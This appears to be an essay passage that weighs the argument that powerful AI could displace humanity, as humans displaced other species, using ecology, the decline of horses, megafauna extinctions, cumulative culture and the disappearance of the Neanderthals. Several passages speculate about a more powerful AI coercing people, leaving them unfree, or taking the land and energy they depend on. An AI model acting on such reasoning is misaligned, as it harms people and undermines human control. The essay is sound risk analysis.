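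The best evidence on replacement comes from plants and the soil fungi that supply them with phosphorus in exchange for carbon. Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, traced this partnership across 3,736 species of seed plant. It has lasted more than 350 million years, and plants have abandoned it only about 25 times. The losses lasted only where the plant had another source of nutrients, such as different fungi, nitrogen-fixing bacteria or, in carnivorous plants, insects. Plants with neither the old fungi nor a substitute were found only in lineages that had lost the fungi fairly recently.

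A cognitive advantage may make a partnership less secure for the other species, because the partner with the advantage is more likely to invent a replacement. People found substitutes for wild honey within a few generations, whereas plants can gain a substitute for a partner only through evolution.

Mutualistic partners can also become competitors when their environment becomes more benign. MIT News' *A mutual breakdown* describes an experiment with two strains of yeast, each of which made a nutrient that the other needed. Once the researchers supplied enough of both nutrients, the strains no longer needed each other, but they still competed for space and food.

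Bronstein and colleagues use a pair of equations to explain why a breakdown can be sudden. They consider two species, X and Y, that would each die out without the other. The growth rate per individual of species X is

−r − cN₁ + yN₂(1 − αN₁)

where:

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of X and Y.
- r is the rate at which X would decline on its own.
- c measures how much members of X compete for other resources.
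- y is how much help each member of Y supplies.
- α measures how much members of X compete with one another for that help.

Suppose the two species are alike and equally common, with numbers N, and let r = 0.16, c = 0 and α = 1. The growth rate is then yN(1 − N) − 0.16. When y is 1, both populations settle at 0.8 if they start above 0.2, and die out if they start below it. Cutting the help by 36%, to y = 0.64, lowers the level at which they can settle to 0.5, a drop of three-eighths. If y is any lower, the growth rate is negative whatever N is, so both species die out.

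Cheating can make a partnership collapse. If individuals that give less still receive as much, evolution favours giving less and less. Many species avoid this by favouring generous partners. In the model, however, favouring them too strongly also causes a collapse, because each side ends up giving more than it can sustain. Real partnerships survive a lot of cheating. Bronstein and colleagues report that it is rampant in most mutualisms, and that some have had cheats for very long periods.

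### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023) argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that people would gain plenty from trading with ants if they could. This is a response to the common argument that powerful AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, carry glue into cracks or look for leaks behind walls. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, and Grace guesses that they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5 a day. People can't get this work by force, because killing the ants would yield little more than dirt and crumbs.

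Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants what to do or promise them anything in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If communication were possible, even a simple deal would help both sides, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house. AI systems can communicate with people, so in this respect people aren't in the position of ants. Honeyguides support the argument, since they and the hunters need only a few calls for an exchange that benefits both.

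Grace acknowledges the difficulty that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. But Grace replies that AI needn't reach that point at the same time as it becomes very powerful, so people might keep some specialised uses for a while.

People might even have something to sell after that, because a producer that is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing what it is least bad at. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. But it doesn't guarantee a living. If an AI could do an hour of a clerk's work for one cent, it would have no reason to pay the clerk more than a cent for that hour, which isn't enough to buy an hour's worth of food and shelter.

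Communication also makes threats possible. One of Grace's examples of a useful deal is "go over there and we won't kill you", which is closer to extortion than to trade. Slave owners could order the people they enslaved to work, which people can't do with ants. Grace's argument therefore gives a reason why a more powerful AI might keep people alive, but much less reason to think it would leave them free. Honeyguides are safer from coercion because, as Lloyd-Jones and colleagues point out, neither bird nor hunter can force the other to cooperate.

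### How a fungus steers an ant

A parasite takes from its host and gives nothing useful in return. *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis*, a fungus that infects carpenter ants in tropical forests, has no brain or nervous system, but it changes where its host goes to die:

1. A spore sticks to an ant and grows through its outer skeleton.
2. The fungus multiplies inside the body while the ant goes on walking around.
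3. The ant leaves its usual trails, climbs a low plant and bites into the underside of a leaf. Its damaged jaw muscles keep it locked in place after it dies.
4. The fungus feeds on the body, grows a stalk from behind the ant's head and drops spores onto the forest floor, where they can infect other ants.

There is good evidence that this behaviour helps the fungus. In 2009, Sandra Andersen and colleagues reported that infected ants in a Thai forest died about 25 cm above the soil, where the temperature and humidity suited the fungus. When the researchers moved dead ants elsewhere, the fungus did worse.

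Biologists don't fully understand how the fungus does this. In 2017, Maridel Fredericksen and colleagues found fungal cells throughout the ants' bodies and wrapped around their muscles, but not in their brains. The fungus may release chemicals that affect the brain from outside.

Parasites can also affect hosts cleverer than ants. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats, infects rats and mice. In an experiment published in 2000, infected rats lost their usual aversion to the smell of cats, which would make them easier for cats to catch. But a 2020 study of mice found that infection made them less anxious in general and less afraid of other predators too. This looks more like a side effect of brain inflammation than a targeted change in their response to cats, though it might still help the parasite.

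In both cases, natural selection produced what would otherwise have required planning. Parasites whose effects on the host helped them spread left more descendants, though none of them predicted what the host would do. But a fungus that takes over one ant doesn't control ants as a species.

### Why people haven't beaten malaria

People have far greater cognitive abilities than the malaria parasite but have not eradicated it. Scientists have known since the 1890s that mosquitoes carry the parasite, and in 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate it worldwide, mainly by spraying houses with the insecticide DDT. The campaign helped eliminate malaria from many countries, but in 1969 the WHO dropped worldwide eradication as an immediate goal. The WHO estimates that in recent years malaria has killed about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa.

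One reason is that mosquitoes evolved resistance to insecticides and the parasites evolved resistance to drugs. *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest of the parasites, multiplies in human blood on a two-day cycle, which amounts to about 4,500 cycles in a human generation of roughly 25 years.

The parasite's numbers matter as much as its speed. A heavy infection can involve a trillion parasites. If one in a billion has a mutation that protects it from a new drug, about 1,000 will survive the treatment before anyone has had time to respond. If they multiply tenfold in each cycle and the immune system doesn't stop them, they will be back to a trillion after nine cycles, or 18 days.

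Intelligence can improve these odds. If doctors combine two drugs, and resistance to each requires a different one-in-a-billion mutation, only one parasite in a billion billion will resist both. A patient with a trillion parasites then has about a one-in-a-million chance of carrying even one that does. This is a large part of why doctors treat malaria with drug combinations. Even so, parasites partly resistant to artemisinin, the most important drug in these combinations, have spread in South-East Asia and emerged in Africa.

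Evolution is only part of the explanation. Sri Lanka had reduced malaria to fewer than 20 recorded cases in 1963, but the government cut back on spraying, and about half a million people caught the disease in 1969. Knowing how to control the parasite wasn't enough without the money and organisation to keep doing it. Sri Lanka tried again, and the WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016.

People have also eradicated one major human disease, smallpox, which had helped Europeans conquer the Americas. The WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Smallpox was easier to eradicate because it had no animal hosts, its symptoms were easy to recognise and one vaccine gave lasting protection. So fast reproduction can offset a huge cognitive advantage for a long time, though not always permanently. Malaria parasites have never controlled human affairs, but they continue to live off people who badly want to stop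 them.

### Domestication and the American horse

In 2022, the biologist Michael Purugganan defined domestication as a relationship in which one species manages the survival and reproduction of another to obtain resources or services. Domestication in this sense doesn't require a large brain. Leafcutter ants finished domesticating the fungus they grow for food about 15 million years ago, as Grace mentions.

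Cattle, like chickens, are very numerous but live under human control. There are about 1.5 billion of them. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627 after people who had no use for it took its land and killed it.

The history of horses in the United States shows what can happen when people stop needing a domesticated animal. The figures below are rounded and come from the US census.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms (millions) | Tractors on farms (millions) |
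|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 5 | 0 |
| 1880 | 12 | 0 |
| 1910 | 24 | less than 0.01 |
| 1920 | 25 | 0.2 |
| 1930 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 1940 | 14 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 1959 | 3 | 4.7 |

Machines initially increased the demand for horses. Railways replaced stagecoaches on long routes, but horses still carried passengers and goods to and from the stations, and farmers used them to pull new equipment. Someone looking at the figures for 1850 to 1910 could reasonably have concluded that horses and machines complemented each other.

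Cars, trucks and tractors then took over the horse's main job of pulling things. The number of horses and mules on farms fell by almost 90% between 1920 and 1959. Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but they had become too expensive. At their peak, horses and mules ate the crops from roughly a quarter of the country's harvested farmland, and they had to be fed even on days they didn't work. Their work still had some value, but less than the cost of keeping them, which is the problem with relying on comparative advantage.

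American owners could have caused the whole decline in horses without any hostility towards them, just by breeding fewer foals. If a horse lives about 20 years, a population whose owners stop breeding it will disappear in about that time, even if nobody kills any. Owners did also sell many horses for slaughter.

Horses were displaced but not eliminated, largely because people found other reasons to keep them. The American Horse Council, an industry group, estimated that there were 7.2 million horses in 2017, most of them kept for recreation, shows or racing. That total includes horses that don't live on farms, so it isn't directly comparable with the census figures, but the number of horses did recover. The recovery depended on what people enjoyed, which horses had no influence over.

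The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that human workers could lose their economic role as horses had. Unlike horses, people can own machines, vote and organise, so they needn't be left with nothing if their work loses value. People were in charge both before and after the tractor, so horses lost their role because people stopped needing them, not because a more powerful rival took over.

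Honeyguides can keep living in the wild as they always have when hunters lose interest, but most horses had no such option because people owned the land they would have had to graze. Even the horses that roam freely in the American West live under human management. The federal government estimated in 2025 that about 73,000 wild horses and burros lived on the public land it manages for them, nearly three times its target, and it regularly rounds some up.

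## How humans came to displace other species

The horses that tractors replaced had nowhere else to live because people already controlled most of the land they could have grazed. People gained that control gradually, and its first large effect was probably the disappearance of most of the world's biggest land animals, or *megafauna*, over roughly the last 50,000 years.

### The loss of the largest animals

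*The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence on which species died out and why. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, including elephants, rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus and the giraffe. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial were among those that died out. Very few mammals weighing between 1 and 9 kg went extinct.

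The losses happened at different times on different continents. The table gives approximate dates, and researchers still dispute when humans arrived in Australia and the Americas.

| Region | Modern humans arrived (years ago) | Large animals died out (years ago) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Evolved there | Over a very long period | Moderate |
| Australia and New Guinea | 65,000–45,000 | Mostly 60,000–40,000 | Nearly total |
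| Europe and northern Asia | About 45,000 | 60,000–5,000 | Severe |
| The Americas | At least 15,000 | From 20,000–15,000 to 7,000–5,000 | Very severe |
| New Zealand | About 750 | About 600 | All the moa (giant flightless birds) |

The main alternative explanation is climate change, since the last ice age reached its peak and ended during this period. Svenning and colleagues reply that earlier ice ages were at least as harsh and didn't wipe out the largest animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and disappeared from both only in the last 10,000 years or so. Also, most of the species that went extinct lived in temperate or tropical regions, not on the frozen steppe.

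Lake mud provides a more local test. Some fungi grow on the dung of large herbivores, so the number of fungal spores in each layer of mud roughly indicates how many of these animals lived nearby. In northern Australia, the spores declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable. In eastern North America, they declined before the sudden cold period that some researchers blame for the extinctions. Mastodon tusks from the species' last thousand years show that the animals matured at younger and younger ages, which suggests they had enough to eat.

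The evidence that humans caused these extinctions is weakest in Australia, where nobody has found a site that clearly shows people killing megafauna. In 1980, the palaeontologist Michael Archer and two colleagues described a cut on the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo as probable evidence of butchery. In *Australia's First Peoples*, Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025) report scanning the same bone. A crack made by the cut stopped at older cracks, which had formed as the bone dried out, so someone had cut it long after the animal died, perhaps while collecting fossils. Archer and colleagues conclude that there is no hard evidence of hunting, though it may still have happened, and note that many species lived alongside people for a long time.

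However, Sam Arman and colleagues studied hundreds of ancient and modern kangaroo teeth and concluded that people were more to blame than climate for Australia's loss of nearly two dozen kangaroo species (Michigan Public, 2025). Larisa DeSantis, who also worked on the leg bone, objects that evidence from one point in time can't rule out a role for climate.

Computer models haven't settled whether climate or humans caused the extinction of large mammals. *Destructive by nature*, a 2025 essay, mentions two recent and sophisticated studies, one attributing the extinctions to climate and the other to humans. Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline*, simulated about 2,000 mammal species and found that climate created poor conditions for the largest animals, and the spread of modern humans then drove them to extinction.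 *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a 2026 review, likewise considers climate alone clearly insufficient to explain the extinctions but accepts that the two causes combined for some species.

The sequence of dates is the best evidence that people were the main cause of the extinctions. It is hard to think of a change in climate that would strike Australia 40,000 years before New Zealand and mostly spare small animals both times. But Svenning and colleagues accept that extinction could take thousands of years after people arrived, which makes their explanation harder to refute in places where people and the extinct animals coexisted for a long time.

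### How a few hunters could eliminate a species

Large animals breed slowly, so hunters can eliminate them without killing very many. Suppose a herd of 10,000 mammoths can grow by at most 3% a year, and a herd of 10,000 deer by 30%. The mammoths can replace 300 losses in the first year and the deer 3,000. Hunters who kill 400 of each every year will eliminate the mammoths in less than 50 years and hardly affect the deer.

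A predator that ate only mammoths would go hungry as they became rare, which would give the population some chance to recover. People could live on deer and plants and still kill a mammoth whenever they found one. This flexibility made people more dangerous to mammoths, and some of it came from their ability to learn new ways of getting food.

However, people with the same brains had very different effects in different places. Africa kept many of its largest animals, while Australia lost nearly all of them. One explanation is that African animals had millions of years to adapt to human ancestors, whereas Australian animals first met humans who were already skilled hunters. Svenning and colleagues also suggest that long-established diseases and parasites may have kept human numbers down in Africa. In either case, the outcome depended on how long humans and their ancestors had lived in a place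 as well as on the hunters' intelligence. The animals' own brain size seems to have mattered less than their body mass, which predicted extinction much better.

### From hunting to farming

At the end of the ice age, there were very few people. *Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million. If they averaged 50 kg each, together they weighed 200,000 tonnes, or about 0.2% of the weight of the world's wild land mammals at the time. People had probably eliminated many of the largest species by then, but they had very little control over what the remaining animals did.

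Farming changed this. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) compares mammals by *biomass*, the combined weight of all the living animals in a group:

| Group | Share of mammal biomass today |
|---|---|
| Livestock and pets | 59% |
| Humans | 36% |
| Wild mammals, on land and at sea | 5% |

People took over the wild animals' share and also greatly increased the total. Land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago, and all mammals together weigh about 1,100 million today. Farmers made this increase possible by clearing land, breeding more productive crops and, more recently, using fossil fuels and synthetic fertiliser. In this respect, people resemble the competitor that widens its niche, whose numbers rise because it has found new resources, while its rivals still decline.

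The biomass of wild mammals has kept falling, from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Marine mammals account for about 90 million of the 140 million tonnes lost, largely because of industrial whaling.

The prehuman estimates are very rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the scientists who produced them warned of this, and that media and campaign groups have largely ignored the warning. Today's figure for wild mammals is also uncertain, because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species. But those species make up most of the weight, and Our World in Data still judges that the wild share must be far below 10%.

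### The brain came long before the power

Fossils also show that people had large brains long before they spread across the world, which counts against the idea that they became dominant once individual brains passed a threshold. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that some people had brains about as large as ours 300,000 years ago, but people lived mostly in Africa for another 240,000 years. They reached the Arctic Ocean about 30,000 years ago and began farming about 12,000 years ago. Since then, their numbers have grown about 2,000-fold.

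Human brains may have improved in ways other than size. In 2018, Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported that they reached their present, rounder shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A late genetic change could therefore have helped people spread out of Africa. Such a change is a much less plausible explanation for farming, which people invented independently on several continents, or for industry, which is only a few centuries old.

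The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks the explanation is cumulative culture. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023), he argues that people depend on knowledge that nobody could work out in one lifetime. Each generation learns it, makes small improvements, often by accident, and passes it on. Large, well-connected groups, which Henrich calls "collective brains", do this faster. Boyd and colleagues, including Henrich, note that the people who left Africa were tropical foragers. To live on the northern steppe, where temperatures stayed at −20 °C for months, their descendants needed tailored clothes, well-built shelters and ways of making heat and light. Genetic changes played only a small part in this adaptation.

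People don't need to understand the knowledge they rely on. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases a vitamin that prevents pellagra, a deadly deficiency disease. When researchers asked why, the cooks said it was their custom. Reasoning for oneself can even be dangerous. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* notes that harmful amounts can remain after the bitter taste has gone. A clever cook who stopped processing the root once it tasted fine could slowly poison the family.

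### Comparing children with apes

If humans are simply more intelligent than apes in general, young children should be ahead on every kind of mental test. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and cause and effect. They did much better on social tasks, such as copying a solution or working out what someone intended, with about 74% correct compared with 33–36% for the apes. Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that children's advantage lies in social skills rather than in greater general computing power. (Michael Tomasello was also one of the researchers on the original study.)

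The comparison has some problems. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, and a ten-year-old child would easily beat them on the physical problems too. Humans also ran the social tests, so the children were tested by their own species and the apes were not. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* reports that children have outperformed chimpanzees on physical tasks in some other studies as well. The 2007 results show that social learning develops early in humans, but they don't show that it is the only mental difference between adults of the two species.

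In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tested cumulative learning more directly by giving groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward than the last. Some children reached the higher stages, usually after others had taught and helped them or after they had copied someone. The chimpanzees and capuchins made much less progress. But in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later found that children could also reach the final stage alone. The box was therefore too easy to show what only a group can achieve.

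### Explorers, epidemics and islands

Franklin's men starved where the Netsilik lived well, and Henrich describes a similar disaster in the tropics. In 1854, Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men, many of them experienced frontiersmen, across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama and ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke, they couldn't make a working replacement. They ate poisonous plants and animals, while monkeys with far smaller brains thrived in the same forest. They fired guns to signal to one another, but the high-pitched sound didn't carry through the trees, where the Cuna used drums. Six men died before a British team with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

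These stories are memorable partly because they ended badly, so they may not be typical. Still, they show that individual intelligence isn't always enough.

Groups sometimes lose knowledge. Boyd and colleagues describe how an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors had no kayaks, fish spears or bows, and couldn't catch the fish that filled the local streams. They remembered these tools but didn't know how to make them. Their population shrank until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. It then began to grow. The Polar Inuit's brains were presumably the same throughout, so this is good evidence that their population shrank and recovered because of changes in what they knew.

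Henrich proposed in 2004 that a small population can lose skills even without an epidemic. In his model, N people in each generation try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better by luck or ingenuity. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where:

- α is how much skill a typical copy loses.
- β is how much copies vary.
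- ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners.

A larger group is more likely to include someone who improves on the original, and the next generation can copy that person. If β is 1, a skill with an α of 8 will improve in a group of more than about 1,670 people, while a harder skill with an α of 9 needs about 4,550. An isolated island of 4,000 people would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

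Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Critics dispute that this was a loss of ability. Tasmanians may have needed fewer bone tools for sewing as the climate warmed, and seals and shellfish may have been better food than fish. We don't know which explanation is right, so Tasmania is weak evidence for the theory.

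Comparisons between many societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies and found more kinds of tool in larger populations. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. But in 2005, Mark Collard and colleagues found that climate predicted the toolkits of 20 hunter-gatherer groups better than population size did. Population may matter more for farmers and fishers, or the link between population size and tools may be weaker than Henrich thinks. The broader claim that people depend on inherited knowledge doesn't require that link to be close.

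Contact with other groups may matter as much as population size. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* uses a model to suggest why Norse farmers disappeared from Greenland in the fifteenth century while the Inuit survived. If only a few specialists know each craft, a society needs more people to preserve all its crafts. The Norse numbered at most several thousand, which may have been too few once they lost touch with other Norse settlements.

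### Does culture itself depend on intelligence?

A defender of the second species argument can accept all this and reply that culture depends on a cognitive advantage. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has access to much of the same culture as a child but picks up very little of it. Boyd and colleagues agree that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee. Henrich also thinks humans evolved special abilities for learning from others, but he believes a change in the environment started the process and growing culture then favoured larger brains. On his account, intelligence is partly a result of culture as well as a cause of it.

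This reply seems right, but it changes the premise. If it is right, the advantage that let people displace other species belonged to groups, and individual intelligence was only one part of it.

The delay between intelligence and power could be much shorter for AI. AI systems learn from written human culture, so they don't need 300,000 years to build their own. Developers can also copy a trained system exactly, whereas a human expert needs decades to train a successor who may turn out worse. In Henrich's model, exact copying would make α zero, and even a tiny population would never lose a skill. It would also make β zero, so improvements would have to come from further training or research rather than lucky mistakes in copying.

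An AI might start with most of what humans know and still have a much smaller lead over people than humans had over other animals. Much practical knowledge is never written down, so Strain's men might still have gone hungry with a good book about the Cuna. People would also keep their own culture and could use some of what AI systems discovered, whereas mammoths could not copy the spear.

### Harm without a plan

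People have eliminated other species mostly by hunting them for food or other products, turning their habitat into farmland, or bringing in rats, cats and other invaders. Deliberate campaigns to eliminate an animal explain only a small share of the losses. In one such campaign, the government of Tasmania paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

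Hunters usually had good reason to want their prey to survive. Whalers needed whales, and mammoth hunters would have been better off if their grandchildren could hunt mammoths too. Dependence protects honeybees because a beekeeper who spares a colony still owns it the next year, but a whaler who spared a whale mostly left it for another crew. Whale numbers began to recover, though only very partially, after governments agreed to ban commercial hunting of great whales about 40 years ago. Needing a weaker species therefore protects it only if the stronger side can also coordinate its own restraint.

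Habitat loss differs from hunting because farmers need nothing from the animals they displace. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat may never think about the frogs living there. Habitat loss is also the closer parallel to Bostrom's mathematical AI, since an AI would have no reason to hunt people for food but might want the land, energy or materials they depend on. People differ from the displaced animals because they would notice and object, and they already own most of these resources.

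Because this kind of harm isn't the goal, people can sometimes stop it without giving up much. Svenning and colleagues report that Europe's wolf population has grown more than 18-fold since the 1960s, and its bison and beavers more than 160-fold, largely because people became more tolerant of them.

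## Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals and modern humans both had spears, so their encounter is the closest thing we have to a natural test of competition between two intelligent rivals. Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for about 390,000 years. Modern humans reached north-western Europe around 47,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals had disappeared.

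Modern humans and Neanderthals both had large brains, and the Neanderthals' were slightly larger on average. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) describes their ecological niches as very similar. Given that similarity, a slight advantage of any kind could have been enough for modern humans to replace the Neanderthals, so the replacement alone doesn't support Bostrom's assumption that modern humans outthought them.

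The outcome is also harder to classify than the mammoths'. Neanderthals died out as a separate population, which counts as elimination here, but some of them had children with modern humans. Their DNA still makes up about 1.7–1.8% of European and Asian genomes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?*

### How different the two minds were

Researchers have to estimate the shape of Neanderthal brains from the inside of the skull. A 2018 study, *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, did this for four Neanderthals. According to Scientific American, the researchers averaged brain scans of 1,185 living people and digitally stretched the result to fit each Neanderthal braincase. They concluded that Neanderthals had a relatively small cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contributes to movement, language and memory,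 and that this may have put them at a disadvantage.

The two groups overlapped even in this tiny sample. The study's figures imply that in the four Neanderthals, the cerebellum was between 11.6% and 14.0% of the size of the cerebrum, the main part of the brain. The highest ratio, in Amud 1, was slightly above those of two early modern humans, Qafzeh 9 and Skhul 5.

*Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) compares such differences with those between living populations, using deformation mapping on brain scans of 100 Han Chinese and 100 Americans of European descent. In 9 of 13 brain regions, these two groups differed from each other more than Neanderthals differed from the modern humans of their time. Schoenemann and colleagues estimate that the Neanderthal differences predict a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 standard deviations. With a gap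 of that size, a random modern human would outscore a random Neanderthal about 54% of the time, assuming scores in both populations followed a normal curve with the same spread.

The argument is weakest where it infers ability from anatomy. In *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, Schoenemann told Live Science that correlations between brain anatomy and cognition are "very weak". Weak correlations keep the predicted gap small, but they also make anatomy poor evidence for or against a real gap. If the size of a region had a correlation of 0.1 with some ability, a difference of one standard deviation in size would predict a gap of only 0.1 standard deviations in ability, and size would explain just 1% of the variation. Deformation mapping would also miss differences in wiring between brains with the same proportions, and it could miss an unusual layout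 because it starts from a modern brain. The true gap could therefore be larger than the 0.14 implied by the skulls.

Some biological evidence supports a real difference. Live Science reports that one of the largest anatomical differences was in a measure associated with attention and inhibition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018) describes fragments of Neanderthal DNA in living people that are linked to altered activity in two genes involved in brain development. But the institute sees no reason to expect a straightforward correlation between overall brain shape and behaviour, so we don't know whether these genes made Neanderthals worse at anything.

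Archaeology provides a stronger case for a cognitive advantage. Around the time of the replacement and in the 10,000 years after it, population density rose twofold to tenfold in many parts of Europe, art became much more common and tools became more complex. Kolodny and Feldman acknowledge that these changes look like evidence of such an advantage, but suggest that contact between the two populations may have caused them. In the Levant, the tools of the two groups were indistinguishable just before the replacement. In Siberia, East Asia and Australia, the full set of new behaviours appeared only 10,000 to 20,000 years later. If modern humans settled those regions without it, a fixed difference in their brains is not the obvious explanation for the changes in Europe. Cumulative culture can vary a great deal between groups with the same brains.

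Modern humans had also met Neanderthals before without replacing them. They were living in the Levant by about 120,000 years ago, but researchers now think those early lineages died out, as Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) note in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*. Neanderthals went on living in the wider region for tens of thousands of years. A difference between the two species' brains therefore can't fully explain why the later migration succeeded, unless modern human brains changed in the meantime, which is possible because their shape changed late.

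### Replacement without any advantage

Kolodny and Feldman's model assumes that Neanderthals and modern humans were equally capable. It has two regions, Africa and Europe (including the Levant), each with a fixed number of bands. At each step, one band dies out at random, and a copy of another randomly chosen band in the same region takes its territory. Occasionally a band from Africa tries to settle in Europe. The two species don't interbreed.

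If migration goes only from Africa to Europe, modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually, because they can arrive again each time they die out in Europe, while Neanderthals cannot return. In a Europe with 100 bands, a newly settled band has a 1% chance that its descendants will one day hold every territory. After 500 such attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is about 99%.

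The result doesn't require one-way migration. When the modern human population was ten times as large as the Neanderthal population and equal numbers of bands migrated each way, Neanderthals took over in only about 10% of simulations. The timing is plausible too. With 5,000 people in bands of 50 and a 12,000-year overlap, the researchers would reject their model only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. A shorter overlap would require faster turnover.

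The model shows that chance and migration alone could have caused the Neanderthals' disappearance, but not that they did. It also assumes the larger African population and the direction of migration. If better tools or wider cooperation had made modern humans more numerous, a group advantage would still have decided the outcome.

*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years, without any modern humans. Birth and death rates were based on recent hunter-gatherers. The populations faced inbreeding, runs of bad luck in births and deaths, and an *Allee effect*, which in this model means that women have fewer children when the population is small, for instance because they struggle to find a partner.

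Inbreeding alone threatened only the populations of 50. The Allee effect was much more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a given year is

0.33 × N/(N + A)

where N is the size of the population and A is the strength of the effect. Without any Allee effect, a woman has a child every three years. In a population of 1,000, an A of about 300 lowers the share to 0.25, or one child every four years, and all ten simulated populations died out. Gaps between births among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a four-year gap is quite ordinary.

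The timing is a problem for this explanation. Neanderthals had lived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years. If bad luck was equally likely to wipe them out at any point in 390,000 years, the chance of it happening in the 7,000 years after modern humans reached north-western Europe would be about 2%. Vaesen and colleagues accept that modern humans may have contributed by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. This seems more plausible than coincidence, and it still doesn't require modern humans to have been smarter.

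Amadei and colleagues propose that Neanderthals disappeared by absorption. In their model, a small number of modern humans join each Neanderthal group at regular intervals and have children there, and neither side's genes are an advantage. If newcomers make up a fraction χ (chi) of the group each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after j rounds is

(1 − χ)ʲ

If newcomers arrive once a century and make up 5% of the group each time, the Neanderthal share falls to about 0.5% in 10,300 years. Across a range of assumptions in the model, replacing nearly all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years takes between 0.8% and 8% newcomers per round. That is much longer than the few thousand years the two populations overlapped in western Europe, although they may have mixed elsewhere for much longer.

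### What the DNA of late Neanderthals adds

The absorption model predicts that late Neanderthals had more and more modern human ancestry over time. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, looked for this ancestry in remains from Belgium and France. They recovered DNA from 27 specimens belonging to at least 11 people, according to Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026).

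A child inherits long stretches of DNA from each parent, and these break into shorter pieces with every generation. If modern humans had joined these Neanderthal groups within the previous 500 generations, several stretches of modern human DNA longer than one centimorgan (a unit of genetic distance) should have survived. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues checked ten Neanderthals, and the longest candidate stretch was 0.41 centimorgans. Including earlier studies, geneticists have now examined 16 Neanderthals from the species' last 10,000 years or so, and none had a recent modern human ancestor.

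By contrast, all 13 modern humans from Eurasia before 40,000 years ago whose genomes are available had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. One possible reason for the difference is that children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans. If so, Neanderthal groups could have lost potential parents to their neighbours without gaining any in return, which would have shrunk their already small population.

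Amadei and colleagues admit that late Neanderthal genomes seem to conflict with their model. They reply that most groups' ancestry was already largely modern human by then, and that the people we recognise as Neanderthals came from the few isolated groups that hadn't mixed. This is possible, but there should also have been intermediate groups, with perhaps half their ancestry from each side, and no one has found one. Absorption may have contributed, but the slow dilution of Neanderthal groups from within now looks unlikely, at least in north-western Europe.

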